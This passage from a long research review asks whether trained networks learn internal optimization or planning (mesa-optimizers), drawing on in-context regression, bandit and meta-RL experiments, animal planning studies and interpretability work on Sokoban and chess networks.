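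It is doubtful that one gradient step counts as search under an explicit objective, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. In the example, the layer adds up known answers, scaled by similarity. It never computes the squared error or compares a weight of 2 with any other weight. One could also describe the sum as smoothing between neighboring examples. Calling the process optimization is more convincing when several layers improve an answer step by step. Even then, the options are explanations of the data rather than actions, so this would not be planning.

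A genuine optimizer should also keep working when the numbers change. Suppose the two examples become (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same rule. The layer, with its fixed learning rate of 0.4, predicts 24 for a query of 3. The right answer is still 6, which least squares would find by choosing the weight with the smallest error. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that a trained linear attention layer handles new tasks but fails when the inputs in the examples follow a different distribution from those in training. In its experiments, larger, nonlinear transformers were more robust. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) adds that a one-layer linear transformer learns ordinary gradient descent only if the training data meet a certain condition, and in general learns something else.

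More recent evidence from full transformers supports the same conclusion. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports sharp failures on a ten-input regression problem when the researchers enlarged the answers or widened the range of inputs, including in settings where classical methods generalize exactly. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes similar failures in transformers trained on least-squares problems, with errors that reflected statistical features of the training data. It concludes that good performance in context does not prove that a network has learned a general procedure. These failures are evidence against a complete regression algorithm inside the network, but the network could still contain a cruder optimizer with settings tuned to familiar inputs during training.

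A rival account describes in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which the network starts with a probability for each task and updates these probabilities as examples arrive. Raventós and colleagues call their networks non-Bayesian above the threshold because the best Bayesian predictor for a fixed set of tasks would memorize that set. Wurgaft and colleagues answer that the general method is also Bayesian if the starting assumption is that any task from the wider family is possible.

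This account describes which answers a network gives, not how it computes them, so it doesn't directly conflict with the account based on gradient descent. Ridge regression gives the best Bayesian answer to Raventós and colleagues' problem, and gradient descent with a penalty on large weights reaches the same answer if it runs long enough, so telling the two apart requires looking inside the network.

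Gibson and colleagues removed connections one at a time and measured how the predictions changed. The general method turned out to be an induction head, a two-layer circuit that completes patterns. The first layer attaches to each state a record of the state before it. The second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what came next. If the sequence so far is B, C, A, B, D, B, the circuit finds that C and D each followed B once and gives them equal probability. The circuit has no objective and considers no alternatives, yet its predictions are close to optimal for chains the network has never seen.

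The memorizing strategy sounds more like search, because its ideal version scores every stored task by its fit to the examples. The circuit that Gibson and colleagues found averages a learned code for each pair of neighboring states into a single summary, instead of going through the chains one by one. Later layers turn that summary into a prediction. When the researchers replaced the summary with one from another chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed that other chain.

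Von Oswald and colleagues have suggested that induction heads could be a special case of gradient descent. Using the term "gradient descent" that broadly would make it less useful for predicting mesa-optimizers, because it would cover a circuit that looks up what happened last time, much like the forager that returns to wherever it last found food.

The two tasks that Ku and colleagues used differ in how useful an internal optimization procedure would be. A pattern-matching circuit can do the first task, which is to find a matching character and copy its label, and learning from context appeared early there. An optimization procedure would be more useful for the second task, fitting a wave to ten points, where reliance on context developed late. A changing environment with reliable cues favored learning from context in both tasks. However, Ku and colleagues did not examine the circuits, so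 their results don't show whether even the wave-fitting task produced an optimizer.

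## How the length of a life or an episode decides whether learning pays

An animal that learns spends part of its life finding things out, and it benefits only if it has enough time left to use the results. Stephens's two kinds of persistence do not account for the length of a life. Even if the best action differs in every generation and stays the same throughout each life, learning can be a mistake when life is short. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, calculated how long a life has to be for learning to be worthwhile in a simple case, then tested whether training produces networks that learn only when their lives are at least that long.

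### A safe option and a risky one

Their model is a two-armed bandit, a gambling task in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, or arms. One arm always pays 0. The other pays a random amount with an average of μ. An episode lasts for T choices and represents a life. At the start of each episode, μ comes from a bell curve centered on −1, so the risky arm is usually the worse one, and μ then stays the same until the episode ends. Three quantities matter:

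- The variety of environments is the spread (standard deviation) of μ across episodes. If it is small, the safe arm is almost always better.
- The difficulty of learning is the spread of individual payoffs around μ. The noisier the payoffs, the more of them the agent needs to estimate μ.
- The lifetime is T.

An agent that never learns can choose the safe arm every time and score 0. A learner tries the risky arm n times, estimates μ, and spends its remaining choices on whichever arm looks better. Its expected total is

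−n + (T − n) × E[μ × p(estimate > 0)]

The first term is the loss from the trials, which average −1 each. The second covers the remaining choices, which earn μ if the estimate is positive and 0 otherwise. E is the average over all possible values of μ. The best n gives the highest total, and if the best n is zero, the best strategy is not to learn.

### The shortest life in which learning pays

Without noise, a single trial reveals μ exactly and costs 1 on average. Each of the remaining T − 1 choices then earns μ if μ is positive and 0 otherwise, which averages E[max(μ, 0)]. Learning therefore pays if

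T > 1 + 1/E[max(μ, 0)]

For a bell curve with mean −1 and spread σ,

E[max(μ, 0)] = σ × φ(1/σ) − Φ(−1/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ(−1/σ) is the probability that the risky arm is better. At a spread of 1, this is 0.2420 − 0.1587 = 0.0833, so T must exceed 1 + 1/0.0833, or about 13.

| Spread of μ | Chance that the risky arm is better | Average gain per later choice | Learning pays if life exceeds |
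|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 237 trials |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.0833 | 13 trials |
| 2 | 30.9% | 0.3956 | 3.5 trials |

More variety shortens the lifetime needed for learning to be worthwhile, but variety alone is not enough. At a spread of 1, the risky arm is better in about one life in six, but the minimum lifetime is 13 choices, so an agent with only ten should never try it. Noise raises that minimum to about 41 if individual payoffs also have a spread of 1, and to about 163 if their spread is 2. With a payoff spread of 2, the agent also needs around four trials before its estimate is worth acting on.

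Lange and Sprekeler conclude that inborn behavior should include both responses that work everywhere and responses to problems that take too long to learn. A fixed habit is therefore weak evidence that a species evolved in a uniform environment. Similarly, if each episode is too short for a network to identify the task, adding varied tasks to its training may improve only its fixed responses.

A short life or episode limits what an agent can gain from gathering information, so it restricts learning more than search. A chess program that already has the rules can search on its first move, however short the game.

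### Networks that learned not to learn

Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on bandit tasks with many combinations of variety and noise. Each network received its previous choice, the resulting payoff and a clock signal. Its weights changed only between episodes, so any learning within an episode had to take place in its memory.

The researchers measured exploration by testing the networks on bandits whose risky arm averaged exactly −1 and counting how often each network chose that arm. Some networks explored and then settled on an arm, while others always took the safe one. The boundary between the two groups was close to the one the formula predicted, and longer lifetimes made learning worthwhile at higher levels of noise.

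They also trained 1,000 networks with different starting weights on a task near this boundary, where learning was slightly better in theory. Some networks learned to explore, but others never tried the risky arm. Farther from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted similar strategies.

The formula suggests why the networks split. With a spread of 1, payoff noise of 2 and a lifetime of 200, never exploring earns 0. One trial gives an expected total of −0.6, two give −0.07, and five, the best number, give 1.05. A network that never explores would do worse if it explored only once or twice, so gradient descent can leave it not exploring even though five trials would do better. Some of Kozielska and Weissing's simulated foragers may have lost the ability to learn for a similar reason.

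In a second task, agents moved around a six-by-six grid with three hidden rewards. The smallest was always in the same place. The medium one could be in any of five places and the largest in any of 11, but neither moved during an episode. After reaching a reward, the agent returned to the start and could set out again. Agents trained for short lifetimes went to the smallest reward over and over. As lifetimes got longer, agents searched for the medium reward, and eventually for the largest.

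Once agents had found the largest reward, they took a shorter route to it. Near the end of an episode, they switched to the small reward if they no longer had time to reach the largest one. Lange and Sprekeler see this as a hallmark of behavior based on a model of the environment. But only the locations of the rewards changed, so training could have stored a route to each possible location and a time to give up on reaching it. The behavior is therefore not conclusive evidence of planning.

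Agents trained with one lifetime length did worse at other lengths, and their performance fell as the mismatch grew. Those trained for very short lives kept collecting the smallest reward even when they had 100 steps. Giving a trained network more time therefore doesn't necessarily make it start learning.

### Lifespan and learning in animals

Biologists have a similar idea, the delayed benefits hypothesis, which holds that a long life gives an animal more time to recover what it invested in its brain. Comparisons between species seem to support it. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* (Minias and Podlaszczuk, 2017) compared 384 species and found that longer-lived birds tend to have larger brains for their body size. The analysis accounted for possible confounders such as geography, clutch size and how thoroughly researchers had sampled each species.

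However, this correlation does not show that long lives favored learning. Clever animals may live longer because they cope better with danger, or large brains may grow slowly and so delay maturity. *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* notes that the causal pathways are not well established. Some studies propose a negative relationship, since energy the brain uses is not available for defenses against ageing. Brain size is also only an indirect measure of learning.

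Evidence on the juvenile period has similar problems. *The degree of altriciality and performance in a cognitive task* links species' scores on a cognitive task to altriciality, which is how undeveloped and dependent their young are at birth. The scores also rise with brain volume, so it is hard to tell whether the extra time for learning or the larger brain matters more. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, the correlation between brain size and the length of the juvenile period was 0.17 in species that learned mainly from others, but −0.53 in those that relied more on learning by themselves.

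Some short-lived animals also learn remarkably well. Most octopuses, for example, live no more than about two years. *Need for speed* (Liedtke and Fromhage, 2019) offers an explanation based on a simulation of 200 foragers. One food required no practice, but two more valuable foods took too long to handle without it. Faster learning reduced the number of offspring. Investment in learning speed peaked when life was just long enough to master the second food, and again when it was long enough to master the third. After each peak, investment fell as lives got longer.

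Suppose a fast learner masters a food in 10 days and a slow one in 30, and each then gathers one item a day. Suppose also that reproductive success is proportional to the items gathered, but the fast learner's larger brain reduces its success by 10 percent. In a 40-day life, the fast learner scores 27 and the slow learner 10. In a 400-day life, they score 351 and 370. Learning is worthwhile in both lives, but speed matters less in the longer one, where the slow learner does better. A longer life can therefore favor learning but also favor a smaller brain, and a comparison of brain sizes would mix these two effects.

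### More attempts at the same task

Researchers can change a network's lifetime without changing its tasks. In several recent experiments, a language model makes a series of attempts at one task and keeps a record of the earlier ones in its context window. Each attempt is an episode, and the whole series is the lifetime.

The clearest comparison comes from Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on five games, including Minesweeper and Wordle. They rewarded one for succeeding in a single episode and the other for its total successes over three episodes of the same game. They then tested both on two tasks that weren't in training, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. On the third attempt, the three-episode version solved 55 percent of the mazes, compared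 with 45 percent for the single-episode version, and 59 percent of the Mastermind puzzles, compared with 21 percent.

Both versions trained on the same games, so the difference is good evidence that lifetime matters separately from variety, but weaker evidence of search. In one maze, the model wrote that it had gone up from that position before and failed, so it would go right this time. A simple rule against repeating failures would produce the same choice.

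*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also compared training on one attempt with training on three, using the same number of attempts per training update for both. The table compares its three-attempt method with the best single-attempt method it tested.

| Task | Success on first attempt, trained on one / three | Success within three attempts, trained on one / three |
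|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 41.6% / 42.4% | 44.1% / 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% / 44.1% | 55.1% / 74.4% |
| Simulated online shopping | 73.4% / 67.8% | 75.2% / 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and shopping, the agents trained on three attempts started lower and finished higher than those trained on one, as expected if they used the first attempt to gather information. In Sokoban their first attempt did not suffer, perhaps because the whole board is visible and there was less to discover. Extra attempts alone tend to raise the success rate, but the agents trained on one attempt were also given three and gained only two or three percentage points.

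The pattern extends to mathematics. In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) trained a small model with up to five attempts per problem. A second attempt raised its accuracy from 45.6 to 52.5 percent, while a model trained on single attempts improved only from 42.3 to 43.2 percent. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model trained on single attempts got a problem wrong five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time in nearly 70 percent of cases.

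Which attempts earn rewards also matters. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, rewarded agents for the improvement from each episode to the next. Over three episodes with scores of R₁, R₂ and R₃, the improvements add up to

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

so only the last score counts, much as a young animal can afford mistakes while its parents feed it. In Sokoban, the chance of at least one success rose from 40.6 percent on the first attempt to 77.3 percent with further attempts.

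An agent may do better after several tasks because it has gathered more useful information or because it uses that information better. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by letting one agent play the first tasks in a series and then handing its record to another. In one game, the agent has to guess a number between 1 and 1,000, and the answer is always one of the same two numbers. In the paper's example, binary search took nine guesses on the first task, but an agent that noticed the repetition could solve the tenth in one. Training on whole series improved both how agents gathered information and how they used it, and the gains carried over to games not used in training.

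### Memory and longer episodes

A long life helps a learner only if the learner remembers enough of it. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language model on three-armed bandits that stayed the same for an average of 1, 3, 10 or 30 episodes. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the model scored 0.04, 0.33, 0.51 and 0.70, respectively. When they kept the average at 30 but cut the context window to 32 tokens, the score fell to about −0.05. In a grid world with longer episodes, cutting the window from 1,024 to 256 tokens reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.12.

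Any learner has less time to benefit when the arms keep changing, so the decline in shorter bandits does not prove that training produced poorer learners. Thompson sampling, a standard strategy that needs no training, fell from 0.61 to −0.07 over the same range. In the bandits, the model still explored when training ignored rewards from later episodes. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that it chose more randomly when uncertain, which produced useful exploration without any reward for it. In the grid world, however, ignoring later rewards reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

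Longer inputs can also delay the point in training at which a network starts to learn from context. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified transformer that the training time needed to form an induction head grows with the square of the number of examples in the context. With more examples, the relevant one has less influence on the initial output and so produces a weaker gradient. But each sequence in this task contains only one question, so a longer context, unlike a longer life in the bandit model, adds examples to search through but no more chances to use what the network has learned.

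Long episodes caused a different problem for the web-browsing agents in *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025). Agents limited to five steps in training learned quickly but often stopped too early in tests that allowed 30. Those limited to 20 learned slowly, because it was hard to tell which of their many actions had led to success. On a larger set of browsing tasks, the original model succeeded 55.8 percent of the time. Training with a fixed limit of 10 steps raised this to 59.1 percent, but a fixed limit of 30 lowered it to 45.2 percent. The best result, 64.8 percent, came from starting with a limit of 10 and gradually raising it to 30. Kozielska and Weissing also had to help learning get established in their foragers.

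## When looking ahead pays for animals

An animal that lives long enough to learn, in surroundings stable enough to learn about, may still gain nothing from planning. If the food is always in the left arm of the maze, a forager that has learned to turn left does not need to plan a route. Planning helps only where comparing outcomes at the time of acting gives better results than a stored response. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* predicts that planning will help animals whose destinations change often and unpredictably and who use a lot of energy to reach them. Simulations of prey escaping a predator show in more detail when planning helps.

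### Escaping a predator in simulation

Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, simulated a prey animal that had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety. The shortest route took 14 moves. The predator was on average one and a half times as fast as the prey. It chased the prey three-quarters of the time and otherwise moved at random. The predator started from a different place in each trial, while the prey's start and goal stayed the same.

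The prey chose its moves in one of two ways:

- The planner used a form of tree search to imagine its own moves and the predator's responses. It simulated up to 5,000 states before each move, then planned again after the predator had moved. When it could not see the predator, it kept a set of guesses about where the predator might be. With four possible directions, 5,000 states cover about six moves (4⁶ = 4,096), so even this planner could not look all the way to the goal.
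- The habit controller had a library of complete routes that had led to safety before. It picked one at the start, favoring those with better past results, and followed it to the end whatever the predator did.

In the simulations of open water, the grid was empty and the prey could see only one to five cells ahead. Survival rose with visual range, and extra planning helped more when the prey could see farther. But at every range, habits did about as well as planning with 5,000 states. Nearly all successful routes ran along the edges of the grid, which kept the prey away from the predator wherever it started, so a prey that remembered such a route gained little by working it out again.

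On simulated land, the prey could see across the whole grid except where obstacles blocked its view. Mugan and MacIver measured clutter by entropy. If p is the share of blocked cells, the formula is

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

They generated 20 random layouts at each of ten levels. The formula gives the shares of blocked cells in the table.

| Clutter | Entropy | Cells blocked | Survival with planning compared with habits |
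|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0–0.3 | 0–5% | No significant difference |
| Middling | 0.4–0.6 | 8–15% | Higher with planning |
| High | 0.7–0.9 | 19–32% | No significant difference |

With few obstacles, the edges were again the best way to safety. With many, only a few routes remained, so the prey could store them. With an intermediate number, several routes could work, and the best one depended on what the predator did next. Obstacles hid and revealed both animals as they moved. Prey that planned hid behind them, sometimes moving back and forth to stay out of sight or to lure the predator the wrong way. A stored route failed here because it had worked against a different series of predator moves.

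To benefit from planning, the prey also had to see far ahead. When Mugan and MacIver limited its view to five cells or fewer in the layouts with the most varied routes, prey that planned survived no more often than prey that relied on habit with an unrestricted view. The planning prey often lost track of the predator and had to plan for an average of many possible positions.

Mugan and MacIver also tested prey that followed habits in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned only when entering or crossing well-connected ones. Their survival did not differ significantly from that of prey that planned all the time. This matters for animals because planning takes time and energy.

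### Limits of the simulation

Mugan and MacIver programmed the planner themselves, so their results show where planning would be useful but not whether evolution would produce it. They also gave the prey a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves. A real animal would have to learn both, and its mistakes would make planning less useful.

Mugan and MacIver took the habits from the planner's successes at 5,000 states so that the two controllers would differ in flexibility but not in knowledge. The equal results in open water therefore show that good habits are enough there once an animal has them. An animal without a planner would have to inherit those habits or find them by trial and error.

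A larger problem is that the habit controller could not react to the predator after setting off. Many animals that do not plan can still dodge. A prey animal could store a response for every combination of its own position and the predator's, about 50,000 in an empty grid of this size, and look up the right one at each step. It would need some memory for when the predator was hidden, but would not have to simulate anything. The simulation therefore probably overstates planning's advantage over the best reactive rules, which are the more likely alternative in a trained network. Such a table would work for only one layout, though, while a planner could use a new map immediately.

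Experiments with mice suggest that real escapes can depend on fairly simple methods. In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, mice explored an arena for about ten minutes before a threatening sight or sound sent them running for shelter. They took one of two side paths in 82 percent of escapes when the straight path was a dead end, and took the straight path in 60 percent of escapes when it was open. The mice had quickly learned which paths led to shelter, and they chose among them largely by length and angle.

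### The move from water to land

Mugan and MacIver suggest that the arrival of vertebrates on land, about 380 million years ago, helped planning evolve. Animals can see roughly a hundred times farther in air than in water. A fish may have only about a second to respond to a predator, and many fish have a specialized neuron, the Mauthner cell, that triggers a very fast escape. On land, an animal could often see danger long before it arrived, and patches of vegetation gave the animal several ways to respond.

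Mugan and MacIver compared their grids with real habitats using lacunarity, a measure of how unevenly gaps are distributed. Planning had a significant advantage over habits in grids that resembled land, but not in those that resembled sparse coastal seagrass or dense underwater habitats such as coral reefs. The most favorable grids had clusters of open and closed areas, as savannas do. The comparison is indirect and uses measurements from only nine land habitats, whose range of lacunarity overlaps with those of both kinds of underwater habitat.

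The timing is also uncertain. In *A short natural history of mental time travels*, Osvath and Johansson (2024) consider it unlikely that the earliest land vertebrates planned. Amphibians still have Mauthner cells, and their brains resemble those of lobe-finned fish in several ways. Osvath and Johansson link planning more closely to the later evolution of warm-blooded animals, which use about 20 times as much energy as cold-blooded ones and have to search widely for food. Mugan and MacIver acknowledge that there is less evidence of planning in reptiles, even though many reptiles live on land and see well.

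Living on land isn't strictly necessary for planning, either. Mugan and MacIver name jumping spiders and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, as the invertebrates with the best evidence of planning. Cephalopods live in water, but like jumping spiders they have unusually sharp vision.

Mugan and MacIver also think planning probably first evolved for slower problems than escaping a predator in view. For example, a mammal that relied on smell might enter a new territory and plan routes around a predator's den. After using those routes for a while, it could follow them by habit. Planning can therefore be useful when nothing is moving, as long as the situation is new.

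### Planning in wild apes

Male orangutans in Sumatra give loud calls that carry for more than a kilometer, and females use them to stay within earshot. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* compares the direction in which males faced during 1,169 calls with where they went afterwards. If the two were unrelated, the angle between them would average 90 degrees. The median angle was 45 degrees one hour after a male's first spontaneous call of the day and 62 degrees after six hours. Calls shortly before nesting for the night predicted the direction of travel until about four o'clock the next afternoon, although this result comes from only about 40 evenings.

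The males had apparently settled on a direction long before they traveled, but how they chose it is less clear. Remembering one good fruit tree might be enough to set a course, without comparing destinations.

Wild chimpanzees prepare for particular tasks. Musgrave, Koni and colleagues (2023), in *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, studied how chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo got tools for collecting termites. Adults brought 120 of their 143 fishing probes with them but only 4 of their 21 puncturing sticks. The probes are fragile, but the sticks last for weeks and are often still at the nest from earlier visits.

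This is consistent with planning, but a chimpanzee that already wants termites could have learned to associate probes with termites. Musgrave and colleagues also cite an experiment in which captive apes made fewer than two tools on average for a future task that required at least eight.

### The associative explanation

In the laboratory, researchers try to rule out such explanations by separating the choice of a tool from its use. In a 2006 experiment by Mulcahy and Call, bonobos and orangutans learned to get food with a tool. They then had to choose it over useless objects and keep it for an hour or overnight before they could use it. In 2017, Kabadayi and Osvath tested ravens with a stone tool and with a bottle cap that the birds could trade for food. The ravens usually chose the useful object, even over a small treat they could eat right away. Both pairs of researchers concluded that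 the animals had planned.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that a model with no ability to imagine the future could produce much the same results. The model stores two kinds of value. One, v, is the value of taking an action in a given situation, and the other, w, is the value of the situation itself. If an action leads to a new situation with an inborn value u and a learned value w′, the updates are

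change in v = α × (u + w′ − v)

change in w = α × (u + w′ − w)

where α is the learning rate. The second update lets value spread backward from food to whatever came before it. A raven that trades a cap for food comes to value the sight of the person who accepts caps. Picking up a cap leads to that situation, so it gains value too.

Lind set α to 0.2, the value of the good food to 6, the value of the small treat to 2, and the starting v of every action to 1. If each practice trial includes both picking up the cap and trading it, and the small penalties for acting are ignored, the value of picking up the cap exceeds 2 after six trials. After 35 trials, the minimum the ravens had with caps, it is almost 6. The model then prefers the cap to the treat, although it never represents the later trade. When Lind removed w, the model failed, because food never directly follows picking up a cap.

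The full model reproduced the main patterns in both experiments, including the ravens' better performance, which Lind attributes partly to their extra training. The model underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone tool. The simulations show that these experiments cannot establish planning, but they do not show that the animals lacked it.

In a 2007 experiment, California scrub-jays, which store food, spent each morning in one of two compartments, only one of which had breakfast. When they were allowed to store food in both one evening, they stored more where there had been no breakfast. They had never been able to store food in the experiment before, so past rewards for storing it there could not explain their choice. But an inborn tendency to spread food evenly might explain it.

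In *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) designed a test in which planning and this tendency predicted opposite patterns. The jays showed neither pattern in two experiments and stored food about equally in all the available places. Only nine birds took part, but the scrub-jay result has also failed to replicate in Canada jays, according to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*.

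A broader analysis also favors simpler explanations. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, modeled 28 experiments, 11 of them on planning. Their main model included hunger, a memory for stored food, and preferences that changed with experience, but it did not simulate future events. A version with an explicit planning module fitted the results no better. However, the good fit is less impressive because Brea and colleagues adjusted the models separately for each experiment, and no single set of parameter values could account for the large differences between experiments.

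### Replies to the associative explanation

*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) reports a stricter test designed by researchers from both sides of the debate. The crows first learned to use a stick, a stone and a hook, each with a different apparatus. They then practiced a sequence with the stick apparatus. They saw it with food inside, chose from five objects in another compartment five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. In the test, the researchers replaced the stick apparatus with the one for the stone or the hook.

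Three of the four crows chose the correct tool in nine, seven and seven of ten trials, compared with two expected by chance. The fourth chose it three times. If the crows had relied only on past rewards, they should have taken the stick instead.

The general value of each tool does not easily explain these results. But a crow could succeed by remembering which apparatus it had seen and picking the tool that went with it, without imagining how it would use the tool. Boeckle and colleagues consider an associative explanation unlikely but cannot rule it out. They suggest removing the apparatus while the crow watches, before it chooses. A crow that was planning should then take the piece of apple on offer instead of a tool it could no longer use.

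The evidence in rodents is more direct. Osvath and Johansson report that rats pause at forks in a maze and look in different directions. During these pauses, place cells, which normally fire when a rat is in a particular location, represent the routes ahead. This suggests that the rat is considering where each route leads, but does not prove that the place-cell activity determines its choice.

The mice that found short routes through new mazes could in principle have learned a separate set of responses for every goal. Pereira and colleagues think this is unlikely, because learning about one goal would then not help with another, and the mice did well on their first day. But they also describe a possibility in which the brain stores how far apart places are. A mouse with this kind of model of the maze could take whichever step brought it closer to the goal, without searching through simulated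 sequences of moves.

Associative learning and planning may also be less separate than the debate implies. Lotem and Halpern (2025) argue in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning* that advanced abilities can evolve through changes in how quickly animals form and lose associations. Suppose a memory gains one unit each time an animal sees something, loses 0.1 units a minute, and becomes permanent at four units. The memory of something the animal sees every five minutes becomes permanent in about half an hour, while the memory of something it sees once an hour never does. With suitable settings, an animal builds a network of lasting associations and can follow them forward to predict what will happen.

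On this account, associative learning could build the map that a planner uses, so evidence that an animal learned by association would not settle whether it plans. Researchers would also need to know whether the animal uses what it has learned to compare possible futures when it acts.

### Task properties that should favor planning

If the same conditions matter in training, networks should be more likely to plan when their tasks have these properties:

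1. Information about later consequences is available before the network has to act. A maze shown from above has this property, while one that reveals only the next junction does not.
2. Several courses of action could work, and the best one depends on details of the current situation.
3. Goals, layouts or an opponent's moves change often enough that complete solutions rarely repeat.
4. The effects of actions follow stable rules that the network can learn accurately.
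5. An early choice can rule out later options, so the step that looks best immediately may lead to failure.
6. Simple reactive rules, such as following the edge or moving straight toward the goal, often fail.

The first three most closely match Mugan and MacIver's results. The fourth reflects the accurate map and predator model they gave the prey, and the last two come from the weaknesses of simpler strategies.

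Experimenters could test the prediction by training networks on escape tasks in which 3, 11 or 25 percent of cells are blocked, with a new layout in every episode. Planning should be most common at 11 percent, and less common there if the networks' view is limited. The most informative moments would be when a network enters a well-connected area, because the part-time planner stopped relying on habits there. If a network used only reactive rules at 11 percent when a planner could score higher, that would be evidence against the prediction, although training might also have failed to find the better strategy.

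## Internal planning found in trained networks

Disputes about whether ravens and jays plan are hard to settle because a simple rule can produce the same behavior as a plan. With a trained network, researchers can inspect its activations as well as its behavior, and they can change those activations during a task. They usually begin with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the network's future actions from its activations.

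A probe can predict a network's later outputs even when the network has not planned them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could predict its outputs far ahead, but the task requires no plan. Researchers therefore also alter the activations that seem to contain a plan and check whether the network follows the altered plan. Even if it does, this doesn't show whether the network compared that plan with any others.

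### Sokoban agents

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes every box in a walled grid onto a target. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used reinforcement learning to train networks to play, without giving them the rules or a search procedure. Their best design, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), keeps a separate set of memory values for every square. In the standard version, three layers run three times before each move, and the memory carries over to the next move. After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99 percent of new levels of ordinary difficulty.

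Guez and colleagues looked for planning in the network's behavior. When they made trained DRCs stand still for a few steps at the start of a level, success on harder levels rose by about 5 percent. Waiting would not help a network that simply looked up a stored response, but it could help either a network that plans or one whose reactive rules need several steps to carry information across the board.

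Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard, counting an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Each probe had only 160 parameters and used the activations for one square at a time, so it could hardly have worked out a route itself. Probes given the board instead of the activations did far worse. The predictions from the activations together formed paths from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had to wait before moving.

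To test whether the agent used these paths, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They changed the agent's activations to mark the short route as one it would never take and to point the agent toward the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of trials, depending on the layer changed. Changing the activations to redirect a box worked in 56 to 81 percent of trials. Random changes of similar size worked in at most 34 percent.

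Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with at least 90 percent accuracy. They also found that the agent sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although every step lowered its score. Its plan was worse than usual when it started a circle, and then changed about 60 percent faster than at comparable moments. Making the agent wait six steps at the start eliminated about three-quarters of the early circles. The agent had apparently learned in training to take more time to compute before an irreversible push.

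The researchers were less sure that the agent searched. They found no record of how good each plan was. The waiting time a level required was also unrelated to the number of positions a standard search program would examine. With low confidence, they concluded that the agent did not generate several plans and choose the best.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan through the network's weights and reached a different conclusion. For each direction, the network has grids of values that are high on the squares where a box or the agent will move that way. They call these grids path channels. The process works roughly as follows:

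1. Activation appears next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It spreads from square to square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. Where two paths leave a square in different directions, they suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. In a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active after the researchers cut the connections responsible for the final step of the process.

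This is search in the sense that the network represents competing routes, rejects blocked ones and selects one. It is less clear how the network scores them. The activations do not measure route length, even though training penalized every step. The network tends to select shorter routes because they connect first. If paths grow by one square per round from each end, a six-square route connects after three rounds and a ten-square route after five, by which time the network may have already selected the shorter one. The 2025 paper nevertheless describes the activations as a learned value function and concludes that the network is a mesa-optimizer.

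The DRC is therefore more like the forager with a map and a built-in preference for open routes than the one that avoided the left arm after berries there made it ill. Its only input is a picture of the board, so it gets no information during a level about whether a target has become worthless. The DRC fits the search part of Hubinger and colleagues' definition better than the part that requires an explicitly represented objective.

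### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, combines a neural network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search, when it picks a move in a single pass through 15 layers. The paper uses 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for the h4 square should affect whether it plays the knight move.

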